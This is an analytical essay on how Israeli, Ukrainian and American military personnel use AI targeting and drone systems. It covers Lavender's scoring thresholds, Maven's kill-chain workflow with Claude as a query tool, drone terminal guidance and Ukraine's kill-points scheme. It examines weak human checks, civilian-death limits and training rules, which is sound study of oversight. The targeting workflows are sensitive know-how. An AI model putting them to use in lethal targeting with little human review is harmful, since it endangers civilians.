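Reservists bring civilian skills to their military service. According to the London Review of Books' *Militarised AI*, technology workers the army mobilised during the war asked their employers for the computing power it lacked. Google gave the army access to AI products, and Microsoft let the army's use of GPT-4 grow twentyfold. Soldiers called fetching classified data for air strikes from Amazon's servers "making an order from Amazon". Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* traces many of the army's wartime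 AI tools to Unit 8200's work with technology professionals.

Janowitz expected technicians with a civilian outlook to tie armies to society. These reservists provided that tie, but the civilian habits they are known to have brought with them were those of engineers who want a system to run faster.

### What the Gospel and Lavender propose

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly recommends buildings and other sites. A Washington Post investigation of December 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald, says it relies on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted messages, satellite pictures and social media for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm looked for a fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging when it buried rockets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once found 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day.

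Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, the program that deals with people, comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said the program learns what known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have in common, then gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones can raise a person's score. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerts officers when a man marked as a target enters his family's home.

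Someone has to set the threshold score at which a person becomes a target. B., a senior officer among the six, said his team attacked at a lower threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that at the peak the system marked 37,000 people.

The officers also said that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred marks, found 90 per cent of them correct, and then let staff adopt the lists without checking each name. But that figure applies only to the threshold in force when the army drew the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threshold of 80 marks 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 are militants. Lowering it to 70 might add 10,000 more, of whom only 6,000 are militants. The number of people wrongly marked would rise from 1,000 to 5,000 and accuracy would fall to 75 per cent, although an operator might still believe it was 90.

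Accuracy also depends on what the army counts as a militant. One source who had worked with the data team was bothered that its training data included civil defence workers, which made the program more likely to mark other people with similar patterns of communication. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) gives the example of a model that looks for males of fighting age with a link to someone in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. A match on those three traits would be weak evidence that the man is a lawful target.

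### Where a person decides

Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it before it entered the army's target bank. The Post reports that a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources until the war began, when the army cut this to one. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. An intelligence official told the newspaper that an officer still had to approve any recommendation.

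The operator's check therefore came after other people had set the threshold and before a commander decided whether the strike would kill too many civilians. The dispute is mainly about how substantial that check was. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave its version in a statement to the Guardian.

| Question | +972 Magazine's sources | IDF | Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | A program that scores people and marks suspected militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence | A program that scores how likely a person is to be a militant |
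| How did staff check a junior target? | In about 20 seconds, to make sure he was male | An analyst had to examine each target independently | Vetting took from three minutes to five hours, but at times staff checked only that the target was male |
| Did they need other evidence? | No | Targets had to meet the definitions in law and army directives | One piece of human intelligence, though some soldiers attacked without any |
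| How many civilians could a strike on him kill? | Up to 15 or 20 | No fixed number; commanders judged each strike | About 15, according to testimonies collected by the group Breaking the Silence |

The six officers are anonymous for good reason, since the Post notes that describing Israeli military technology without permission is a crime. The Guardian's *The Machine Did It Coldly* is not independent confirmation of their story, because it relies on the same testimony, which +972 Magazine shared in advance. *Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, cites sources who confirmed that the army used all three programs widely. This supports the claim that Lavender was important, but not the figure of 20 seconds.

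The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One put the limit on civilian deaths at 15 and another at 20. They said the army approved the use of Lavender's lists without individual checks about two weeks into the war, but one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. Others described the list growing some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. People who worked in different rooms may remember different phases, but the discrepancy makes it hard to say how many strikes followed the 20-second check.

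The army's denial has gaps too. The army says it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. But in a 2023 lecture, which +972 Magazine obtained on film, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and ranks the results. The two descriptions may be closer than they sound, because Opinio Juris describes Lavender as sorting people into classes and then placing their profiles on a layer that analysts can view, and an official could call that layer a database without mentioning the model that filled it.

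Nobody outside the army knows how many people died because Lavender wrongly marked them. Taking 10 per cent of 37,000 would not give the answer, because the army did not necessarily strike everyone on the list, and the list changed with the threshold. The army denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

### Twenty seconds, or the orders behind them

In a footnote to their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement.

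Their evidence doesn't fully support the first of these claims. They cite only the Post's investigation, which reports checks lasting up to five hours. But that range covers targets from both the Gospel and Lavender, and the same article says staff sometimes confirmed only that the target was male. Staff could have spent 20 seconds checking some junior targets and five hours checking a tunnel or a senior commander in the same week.

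Their second claim is much stronger, and even the officers who described the 20-second check support it. B. said that he checked dozens of targets a day in this way. If he checked 60, the work took him 20 minutes:

60 × 20 seconds = 1,200 seconds = 20 minutes

He presumably had other duties, but a lack of time can hardly explain such a short check. He said the army had decided that junior targets did not deserve a longer one. Another officer defended this choice, saying that in war there was no time to build a case against every junior militant and that the errors had to be accepted.

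These operators believed that about one mark in ten was wrong, and they approved the marks because their orders allowed that error rate. Automation bias is therefore a poor name for much of what the officers described. Training them to recognise the program's mistakes would have changed little unless the army had also let them look for mistakes. The check on a target's sex could catch only women whom Lavender had marked, but B. said that most errors involved cases like a man whose brother, a Hamas member, had given him a phone.

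The limits on civilian deaths had a more visible effect. B. said that after the first week the army lowered the limit for a junior target from 15 to five, and his team found it very difficult to attack because it could no longer bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The team's members, software and mood had not changed, but the lower limit protected families they would have bombed the week before. The limit later rose again.

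Earlier limits on civilian deaths were far lower. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli army, told the Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. An American general quoted by +972 Magazine said his forces typically accepted no civilian deaths for a low-level commander in the war against Islamic State.

### Doubts with nowhere to go

Two former senior commanders told the Post that Unit 8200 used to have a "culture of warning", in which low-level analysts could object by going over their bosses' heads to brief top commanders. They said that the emphasis on technology wore this culture down. Under Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, the unit hired more engineers, cut its Arabic specialists and removed several leaders whom colleagues considered resistant to AI. Before the October attack, an experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plans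 for breaking into Israel could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

These former commanders have an interest in blaming technology for a disaster that happened to their old unit. The warning that went unheard was also about an attack on Israelis, not the safety of Palestinians. But both kinds of warning depend on a junior person reaching someone senior who will listen. Reports to senior commanders also did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander who could not tell had no reason to ask what the operator thought of the algorithm.

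One intelligence soldier told the newspaper that before a bombing campaign against some 50 buildings, his unit had to use a program that estimated the share of residents still at home. The program divided the number of mobile phones in a district by its usual population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, a green light appeared and the building could go to a commander for a decision. In a district of 1,000 people, 240 phones would give 24 per cent and a green light. But if another 100 adults had phones that were out of power and 150 children had no phones, 490 people would still be there, or 49 per cent.

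The soldier was stunned by how crude the method was, and thought phoning residents would have been slower but more accurate. He understood the flaw and cared enough about the residents to be troubled by it. The article does not report that his objection changed anything.

The officers in +972 Magazine's investigation had doubts. One called the junior militants "garbage targets" and was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill one. B. felt that a strike expected to kill more than 100 civilians crossed a red line. Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him then and seemed a serious decision only in retrospect. Their published testimony contains no clear case of an operator holding back a target because of the family in the house.

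### Who refused, and when

In September 2014, soon after an earlier war in Gaza, 43 reservists and former members of Unit 8200 published a letter refusing to take part in operations against Palestinians. They objected that the unit spied on people who had nothing to do with violence, and that Israel used the information to press Palestinians into becoming informers. Around 200 other reservists from the unit signed a letter condemning them.

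The refusers spoke as reservists, after they had left full-time service. *The limits of socialization and the underproduction of military violence* (2017), by the political scientist Devorah Manekin, offers one explanation. Manekin studied Israeli soldiers who resisted violence during the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, and argues that resistance can grow and become more open when soldiers hold competing norms and have social support for their dissent. A reservist's colleagues, friends and perhaps partner outside the army may provide both.

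Another, simpler explanation is that conscripts may have had the same doubts all along and waited until voicing them was less risky. A conscript who refuses has to live on a base with the officers she has defied and may go to prison, while a reservist has a job to return to. The letter cannot show which explanation is right, and the 200 who signed against it had also returned to civilian life.

The pattern since 2023 is similar but less clearly about targeting. Before the war, thousands of reservists threatened to stop volunteering in protest at the government's plan to weaken the courts. In December 2023 the army jailed Tal Mitnick, an 18-year-old who refused to enlist because he opposed the war, so he objected before any military training. In April 2025 about 250 former members and reservists of Unit 8200 supported a letter from air force reservists and veterans who wanted the hostages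 in Gaza brought home even if this meant ending the war. The air force letter mentioned the deaths of innocent civilians, but its main demand concerned Israelis. The army said it would dismiss the active reservists who had signed.

Some of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine had joined their targeting rooms straight after the October attack. They spoke within about six months of joining, and the sources agreed that the mass bombing of junior militants had stopped by then. B. said he spoke partly because he had come to believe the policy endangered Israelis, since bereaved families would be easier for Hamas to recruit.

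Sending operators home may thus let their doubts surface, but only after the strike. This could still protect people in the next round of fighting if reservists came back with questions and their commanders wanted to hear them. But if an army dismisses reservists who sign letters, the group it calls up next time will be more obedient.

### What long deployments do to soldiers among civilians

Two studies of Israeli veterans provide better evidence about service itself, although both concern ground troops. In *Violence Against Civilians in the Second Intifada* (2013), Manekin asked why some combat soldiers were more likely than others to hurt civilians without orders, which she calls opportunistic violence. An example would be a soldier beating a detainee at a checkpoint because a friend died the day before.

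The longer soldiers had been deployed among civilians, the more likely they were to take part. Manekin concludes that long deployments erode social and moral norms. The link was stronger in units with weak command structures, so she thinks good discipline can prevent much of the damage. *Deviant Cohesion and Unauthorized Atrocities* similarly attributes atrocities by American troops in Vietnam to units that combined close friendships with weak discipline.

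This is some of the most direct evidence for rotating soldiers in and out of combat duty. The Israeli army normally alternates deployment with training, but during the uprising it suspended nearly all training and kept soldiers continuously in the occupied territories. An army that wants to limit abuse could return to alternating the two, starting with the units whose officers have the least control.

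It would need to measure the rate of violence per month, because erosion would show up as a higher rate late in a tour. Counting the soldiers who have ever hit someone would be misleading. A soldier who spends 12 months at checkpoints has twice as many days on which he could hit someone as a soldier who spends six, so the count will rise even if nobody's norms change. The army may also leave its units longest in the most violent places, in which case some of the apparent effect of time comes from the place. Moving a unit does not necessarily protect civilians either, since the unit may meet other civilians in its next post. Good Authority's *Why do some Israeli soldiers use unauthorized force* describes the Kfir Brigade, whose soldiers had been involved in several incidents of abuse in the West Bank, and which Israeli media then expected to deploy in and around the Palestinian city of Hebron.

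The finding applies less well to a targeting room, because the rules there can permit the harm. A strict officer can stop a soldier from beating a detainee, which is against the rules, but will also make sure that an operator follows a policy allowing up to 15 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant's house. The strong command that protected civilians at checkpoints could therefore make a permissive targeting policy more efficient. Rotation may still help operators who have grown tired or careless, but nobody has published a comparison of Israeli analysts' decisions early and late in a posting.

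### How combat changed soldiers' politics

*The Political Legacies of Combat* (Grossman, Manekin and Miodownik, 2015) studied how combat affected soldiers' political attitudes after their service. The figures below come from the 2013 working paper. The survey covered 2,334 Jewish men who had finished compulsory service. About half had enlisted between 1998 and 2003, and the rest between 2004 and 2009.

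Men who want to fight may already be more hawkish, so the researchers used the army's medical examination. Every recruit receives a health score, and those below a cutoff are ineligible for combat. Of the men above the cutoff, 49 per cent had served in combat, compared with 6 per cent of those below it. Hearing loss or an allergy should not affect a person's views on peace talks, so the cutoff serves the same purpose as Argentina's draft lottery. The estimates apply to the men who fought because their health scores made them eligible.

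Among men who served during the uprising, combat lowered support for reconciliation with the Palestinians by 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average man to about the 38th percentile. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8 times in 100, above the usual cutoff of 5. The effect on voting was clearer, with former combatants choosing parties 0.7 points further right on a nine-point scale in the 2013 election. An estimated 46 per cent of them supported a conciliatory solution such as two states, compared with 59 per cent of men who had not fought.

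The researchers found no clear effect on men who served after Israel left Gaza in 2005, when ground troops saw much less violence, so learning to be a soldier did not by itself harden them. Combat moved men from left-wing, centrist and moderately right-wing homes to the right. It seems to have moved those from far-right homes somewhat to the left, so soldiers' political views became more alike.

This supports part of the worry about civilian norms. After hard fighting, many men no longer held the views they had learned at home, and the change was still visible nearly a decade later. *In Israel, Intense Combat Experience Decreases Support for Negotiations* (Manekin and Grossman, 2015) recommends programmes that help former combatants return to civilian life and foster respect for human rights. Going home was evidently not enough to reverse the change, since the shift in voting was larger in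 2013 than at the men's first election after their release.

These results are hard to apply to Unit 8200's analysts because the comparison group consisted of soldiers in non-combat roles, which presumably included people at intelligence desks. The study therefore cannot show how desk service compares with no service. It does suggest a risk in moving people between posts. An army that fills its targeting rooms with former infantrymen gains operators who know what a street battle looks like, but they may also be more inclined to think that only force works. But opposing a two-state solution is different from accepting the death of a family, and a hawkish operator may still apply a strict rule faithfully.

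### When people at home are angry too

A more basic difficulty is that civilian ties may not restrain soldiers when civilians also want revenge. B., who entered a targeting room straight after the October attack, described the atmosphere as "painful and vindictive", and other officers spoke of hysteria and revenge. These feelings need not have come from military training, since many Israelis who had never used a targeting program felt the same.

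In a Tel Aviv University poll from the early weeks of the war, more than half of Jewish Israelis said the army was using too little firepower in Gaza, and about 2 per cent said it was using too much. The poll did not report conscripts' views separately, but conscripts come from these families and go home to them on leave. A young analyst who shared her parents' view of the war would have had little reason to object to a limit of 15 civilian deaths.

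B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". An angry soldier might well pick worse targets than Lavender did, but people in the same army, in the same weeks, chose how low to set the threshold and how many civilians a strike could kill. The program applied their decisions without anger, on a scale that no grieving soldier could have reached. B. also said that the machine's coldness made the work easier, which is troubling if hesitation was one of the few protections left.

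Israeli civilian norms have also restrained the use of force. In 2002 the air force dropped a one-ton bomb on the home of Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing. It killed him, his wife, their daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children. According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the bombing caused an uproar in Israel as well as abroad. The next year, when Hamas's leaders met in a residential building, the army used a quarter-ton bomb because it feared killing the neighbours, and the leaders escaped.

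The public criticism of 2002 changed what commanders ordered a year later, during an uprising in which suicide bombers were killing Israelis in buses and cafés. It influenced the people who chose the bomb, so no analyst had to disobey an order. By October 2023, the Israeli public was applying little pressure of that kind. An operator who wanted to protect families in Gaza would have needed convictions that most of her neighbours did not share, or a rule that applied regardless of public feeling.

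## Ukraine's mobilised drone operators

Ukraine can keep its mobilised soldiers in service until it declares a demobilisation, whereas Israeli reservists return to civilian jobs between call-ups. Many of Ukraine's drone operators were civilians when Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and some have been in uniform ever since. If civilian norms depend on regular contact with civilian life, these operators should find them unusually hard to keep.

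### Learning to fly in a few weeks

Some operators begin at schools that also admit civilians. Crimes.bg's *Пилотите на военни дронове в Украйна минават през смъртоносния тест "Killhouse"*, relaying a Business Insider report, describes an academy that combat pilots of Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps founded about two years ago. Trainees steer small quadcopters through hoops and past hanging tyres in a warehouse, towards a mock Russian tank. Most are soldiers, but civilians and defence-industry workers also attend. Some trainees are over 60, and others are 15 and need their parents' permission. The basic course costs Ukrainians about $180.

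Those teenagers learn to fly combat drones as part of civilian life. This makes it harder than it was with conscripts in Argentina or Germany to distinguish what a Ukrainian recruit brings from home from what the army teaches him.

In RBC-Ukraine's *Від симулятора до фронту*, instructors say they can teach someone to fly in a few days, but that combat missions take weeks of practice. Courses usually last from two to six weeks and combine theory, flying and, most recently, simulators, where a crash doesn't destroy a drone. While flying, a pilot has to keep track of weather, terrain, jamming and both sides' troop movements, and a reconnaissance crew must also find targets and correct artillery fire.

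Longer courses are hard to fill. Mykola Smetaniuk of Come Back Alive, a Ukrainian foundation that supports the army, said that commanders ask for trained people but are not ready to let anyone go for a month and a half. He also described lingering distrust of the training centres, although more of their instructors now spend time in combat units and teach what they learn there. The defence ministry counted more than 5,000 operators trained in 2025, according to UNN's *In 2025, Ukraine trained over 5,000 drone operators*.

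Some of the teaching would suit people who have had technical jobs, though it is unclear what share of operators had one. Interfax-Ukraine's *Victory Drones and F-Drones launch engineering course for military* describes a three-week course for soldiers that covers soldering, antennas, video signals, flight-control software, 3D printing and repairs. Graduates receive an official military speciality.

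The published programme of that course includes nothing on the law of war, which is unsurprising in a course on building and mending drones. Pilots may learn some law in their theory lessons or in basic training, but it is unclear how much. A short course would have room for some law, since the ethics lesson that seemed to improve American soldiers' conduct in Iraq took 90 minutes at most. Drone pilots would need different examples, because an infantryman who sees raised hands can take a prisoner, while a pilot several kilometres away has to recognise the gesture on a poor picture and has no easy way to hold the man.

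### What the software does during an attack

Many of these pilots fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, which send live video to the pilot and usually destroy themselves when they hit a target. In *The human firewall* (2026), Mark Baines of the consultancy Nous Group describes several uses of AI in Ukraine's drones. Software searches the video for movement and sorts what it finds, so people spend less time watching video and more time checking the results. It also compares the ground below with the expected view, so a drone can navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. Baines calls these uses narrow autonomy. It is unclear how many drones have it.

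AI most affects an operator's choices when it guides the drone in the last stretch of flight. Suppose a pilot marks a lorry on a supply road, and jamming cuts the link as the drone dives. An ordinary FPV drone would probably miss, but one with this terminal guidance tracks the lorry and steers itself into it.

The pilot still chooses the target, such as a lorry, before the software locks on. But if jamming then cuts the link and the driver jumps out with his hands up in the last few seconds, the pilot can neither see him nor turn the drone away, so any restraint has to come before the lock. Jamming used to protect such a driver by accident. The software removes that protection, although nobody decided that he should die. A fibre-optic cable could also overcome jamming, and it would leave the pilot in control. DroneXL (2025) reports that Russian drones with such cables have resisted jamming.

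A mobilised Ukrainian drone pilot has more information about his target than an Israeli analyst who received a name and a score. He normally sees the vehicle or person before he attacks, as the American drone crews did, and his targets are mostly soldiers at the front. The hard cases for his norms therefore involve mistaken identity less often than enemies who are wounded, fleeing or trying to surrender.

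### Service without an end date

Under martial law, Ukrainian soldiers cannot leave the army at will, as Novyny.LIVE's *Звільнення з ЗСУ за 12 балів* explains. The law allows discharge for reasons such as age, disability or family circumstances, but not for having served four years. The 2024 mobilisation bill provided for discharge after 36 months, but lawmakers removed the clause at the last minute, reportedly after the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, intervened.

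Serhiy Hnezdilov, a drone operator now aged 26, announced that year that he had gone absent without leave. He wanted to draw attention to soldiers' exhaustion and to win fixed terms of service. The authorities charged him but later cleared him and returned him to his unit, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine's army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion* (2026).

In June 2026 the defence ministry introduced contracts with an end date. *Deferment* in the table means a period in which the army may not call a person up again.

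| Rule | Status | When a drone operator may leave | Deferment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | In force | At demobilisation, or earlier on a few legal grounds | Depends on the grounds |
| 36-month limit | Parliament dropped it in 2024 | After three years | None on offer |
| Combat contract | Open since June 2026 | After 24 months | At least six months |
| Ombudsman's points | Proposal of November 2026 | After 12 months of combat missions | One year |

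Time at the front lengthens the deferment under the contracts. In an example given in *Ministry of Defence has outlined army reform*, on the news site Censor.NET, an assault soldier serves ten months, four of them on the front line. Each of those four months earns three months at home, which, added to the basic six, gives a year and a half:

6 + (4 × 3) = 18 months

Soldiers who do not sign new contracts will serve until demobilisation, a deputy minister confirmed in The Kyiv Independent's *Soldiers who decline new contracts will keep serving until demobilization*. By October only 8,600 had signed, according to a lawmaker quoted in UA.News' *Military Officials Criticize Fedorov's Contracts; Khmara Is Drafting New Terms of Service*. Experienced soldiers resented getting much the same terms as new recruits. Drone operators also complained that the large pay rise went to infantry and assault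 troops. Yevhen Khmara, who has since replaced Mykhailo Fedorov as defence minister, is reviewing the contracts.

The contracts would return operators to civilian life only temporarily, since the army can call them up again when the deferment ends. One soldier told reporters that nobody would hire a man who was "still government property". If he is right, a pilot on his six months at home may have no job and few colleagues. The break would let him sleep, but he would have much weaker ties to civilian society than a reservist has, so it may do less to preserve his civilian norms.

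The military ombudsman, Olha Reshetilova, proposed in November that soldiers be discharged once they earn 12 points. Glavred's *Звільнення з армії за 12 балів* reports that a month of carrying out combat orders in the combat zone would earn one point, and an ordinary month in the rear would earn 0.2. A pilot on constant combat missions would finish in one year, while a clerk would need five. Viktor Taran, an army officer and commentator, liked the idea of a clear end date but wanted the count to start from each soldier's first day. He also objected to the low score for service in the rear, because the army orders people to serve there.

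Neither the ombudsman nor the government is proposing to release everyone. The chief of the General Staff, Andrii Hnatov, has ruled out mass demobilisation for now because too few recruits are arriving, according to UNIAN's *В Україні розробили чіткі критерії для демобілізації*. In mid-November the defence ministry had several drafts of a bill on terms of service but had not chosen one.

The argument about discharge also shows that drone pilots can be hard to replace even though their initial training takes only six weeks. They gain most of their skill afterwards, as tactics and equipment change, and the state is afraid of losing people who have it. Hawley made a similar case for keeping Patriot operators in their posts, but in Ukraine the same policy keeps people from going home.

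### Two months at a position

The army did limit how long troops stay in a combat position before being relieved, which is separate from discharge. On 30 April 2026 Syrskyi ordered commanders to keep troops in a position for no more than two months and to replace them within the following month, so soldiers could spend up to three months there. Commanders must also provide medical examinations and rest, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's commander-in-chief signs order on mandatory rotation of troops on front lines* (2026). Before the order, some troops had stayed in place for more than 100 days at a time, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Syrskyi orders soldiers' mandatory rotation from front-line positions after 2 months*.

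Accounts of the results conflict. The Public reports Syrskyi's statement that units had completed 72 per cent of rotations and that around 20 soldiers had held their positions for more than 200 days. A few weeks earlier, the ombudsman's office had said that the 60-day rule was impossible to follow in most cases. Both sources are biased. The ombudsman's staff worked from complaints, which come from places where rotation has failed, while Syrskyi depends on reports from commanders he has threatened to punish if they disobey.

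Neither account separates drone crews from infantry, so neither shows how long drone pilots stay at their posts. The order covers every unit on combat missions at the front, and operators say they, too, often work close to the front line.

Rest could affect conduct as well as health, since Manekin found more unauthorised violence among Israeli soldiers after long deployments among civilians. Her result applies only loosely to Ukrainian pilots, who have far less contact with the people they might harm. The two-year contract may also be long for this work. Among American drone crews, who slept at home, distress was more common after two years in the same duties.

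The June reforms also made it easier to change units. Soldiers can use a phone app to request a transfer within their corps, a group of about five brigades. Before the reforms, some soldiers deserted badly run brigades to join better ones. Transfers might protect an operator's conscience in a way that rest does not, because a pilot whose commander jokes about shooting prisoners could request a transfer. However, the pilot who replaces him might be less bothered by the jokes.

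### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine also rewards drone units for what they destroy. The Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, began in 2024 and works like this:

1. A crew hits a target and submits the video.
2. Officials confirm the hit in DELTA, the army's battlefield data platform.
3. The unit receives points according to the type of target.
4. It spends them on Brave1 Market, a government website that sells drones, ground robots and jamming equipment.

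The 3rd Separate Assault Brigade was the first unit to use the updated scheme in 2025 and received its order in six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. Since then, more than 400 units have ordered over 500,000 drones, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*. Their purchases of all kinds totalled more than 33 billion hryvnias (roughly $740 million) in under a year.

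The government sets the point values and changes them as the war changes. In mid-2025 units earned 8 points for destroying a tank and 25 for killing a Russian drone pilot, according to DroneXL. Units also earn points for reconnaissance and rescues, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine turned combat into currency*. The ministry has extended the scheme to snipers and air defence.

The scheme's defenders argue that supplies should go where they do the most good. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency behind it, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). UNITED24 Media, a government-run outlet, makes the same case and adds that the market lets soldiers choose equipment they trust. The ministry also values the verified record of hits, since a commander who has to show a video cannot easily invent a success.

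The scheme may still measure supply as much as skill. Suppose two equally good crews each hit a target with one drone in five. A crew with 100 drones will record 20 hits and a crew with 50 will record 10, and the better-supplied crew can then exchange its extra points for still more drones.

### Whether points change what a pilot is willing to do

Pilots can want points badly without enjoying the contest, because the prize is equipment that may keep them and their comrades alive. Ukrainians also hardly need a leaderboard to want to destroy a tank, since Russia has invaded their country. Both motives weigh against the worry that a league table turns killing into a game. The Philadelphia Inquirer called the competition a "literal first-person shooter", and The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'* mentions a leaderboard.

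The point values could do more harm, or more good, than the game-like style. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that units earn points for incapacitating soldiers as well as for killing them. The law of war protects a soldier whose wounds have put him out of the fight, and a crew gains no points by striking him again unless a kill earns more than a wounding. A high point value for live prisoners would give even a vengeful pilot a reason to accept a surrender.

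An official who edits a list can change what thousands of pilots look for, much as Israel's limits on civilian deaths changed which houses its teams attacked.

Video review might also restrain crews, since someone outside the unit sees each hit they claim. Sparrow expected recording to make drone commanders careful. But a reviewer confirming a hit may not be looking for a white cloth in the corner of the picture, and a crew can withhold a video that would get it into trouble.

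According to The Guardian, competing teams killed or wounded 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, by Ukraine's own count. The number of teams had risen from 95 to 400 since August, so the total would probably have grown even if points motivated nobody. The count also does not show whom the pilots spared.

### What soldiers have said, and what remains unknown

In interviews about the reforms, soldiers talked mostly about discharge, pay and commanders. In The Kyiv Independent's *Long-awaited military reform falls short as troops express continued frustration*, a drone operator named Oleksandr said that conditions get worse the longer people stay. Artem Chapeye, a novelist who joined in 2022, called the new contracts an "abomination" and compared soldiers to serfs.

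Their complaints are evidence that one civilian norm has survived. After years of war, these soldiers still expect the state to explain itself and still criticise it in public, as Hnezdilov did at the risk of prison. An army of such people has not learned the silent obedience that critics of military socialisation fear, but those who speak to reporters may be its boldest members.

The operators' frankness is weak evidence of restraint, because they were not discussing prisoners, wounded enemies or doubtful targets. A man can argue with his generals about leave and still want every Russian on his screen dead. There is no direct evidence on the values that matter most for this group, including any comparison of operators' beliefs before they joined with their beliefs now.

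Units joined the points scheme at different times, which gives researchers one way to study the operators' conduct. They could compare how units that joined in August 2025 and similar units that joined in September treated wounded or surrendering soldiers before and after joining. They would need recordings of whole flights, including those on which the pilot found a target and did not attack, because crews choose which videos to submit for points.

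## American targeting staff and the Maven system in the 2026 Iran war

A Ukrainian drone pilot usually sees the vehicle or person he attacks. American staff who plan missile strikes may know a target only from a database entry and satellite pictures, and someone else fires the missile. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, where more than 150 people died.

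The staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the American attack, had prepared targets with the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir. The most detailed public account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. It draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and on more than two dozen other people.

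### How a possible target reaches a commander

Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders and their staff. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said that people had previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand. In outline, a target now takes this route:

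1. Satellites, intercepted signals and existing intelligence records supply the data.
2. The software marks possible targets, or staff load sites that a database already lists as military.
3. Staff move a possible target into a digital workflow and judge whether hitting it would serve the aims of the operation.
4. Imagery specialists, targeting officers and lawyers review it.
5. A commander approves or rejects the strike, and a launch crew fires.

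Maven users can query the data in plain English through Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, according to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026). CBS watched American forces use Maven in an exercise in Morocco, where a person approved the target at the end. An Army officer there said one decision had taken three minutes and might have taken two or three hours five years earlier.

Centcom's staff made a similar time saving before the attack on Iran, when they cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some of those hours had gone to tasks that take very little judgment, such as copying a position from one program to another. But slow work also gives people time to look at a picture twice or mention a doubt to a colleague. None of the officials said how much of the saving came from routine tasks and how much from time for such checks.

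### Fewer people for each target

Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote the comparison of Patriot and Aegis, reported in 2024 that with Maven, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures compare the two groups' output, so they do not show which would have made more mistakes.

It does imply that fewer people's norms bear on each decision. Suppose that a target is doubtful, and that each person who handles the file has a 2 per cent chance of noticing the problem and speaking up. If 30 people handle it, the chance that at least one of them objects is 45 per cent. If three people handle it, the chance is 6 per cent:

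1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06

To get back to 45 per cent, each of the three would need an 18 per cent chance of catching the problem. These numbers are invented, and real staff do not act independently. Members of a large team may each assume that somebody else has checked, which is less likely in a small team. Even so, an army that cuts its targeting staff this far has to select and train them much more carefully, because one careless person can do more damage.

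### What the rules ask of operators

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter first issued in 2012 as deputy defence secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The armed services must certify that operators have trained in this judgment and in the law of war, and must review the training periodically to make sure that operators and commanders understand a system's limits in realistic conditions.

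That is a good description of what Maven's users need, but the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, a program that helps put a building on a target list is not a weapon. The strictest American training rule may therefore protect people from badly prepared weapon crews but not from badly prepared targeting staff. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles apply more broadly and require relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, but they do not mention certification.

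The word "appropriate" also lets the Pentagon decide that a small amount of judgment is enough. According to The Cove, British defence policy uses the stronger phrase "meaningful human control", but qualifies it by referring to human involvement that suits the context.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, fits Maven better because it covers military AI in general. States that endorse it undertake to train the people who use such systems, or approve their use, to understand what the systems can and cannot do and to guard against automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding.

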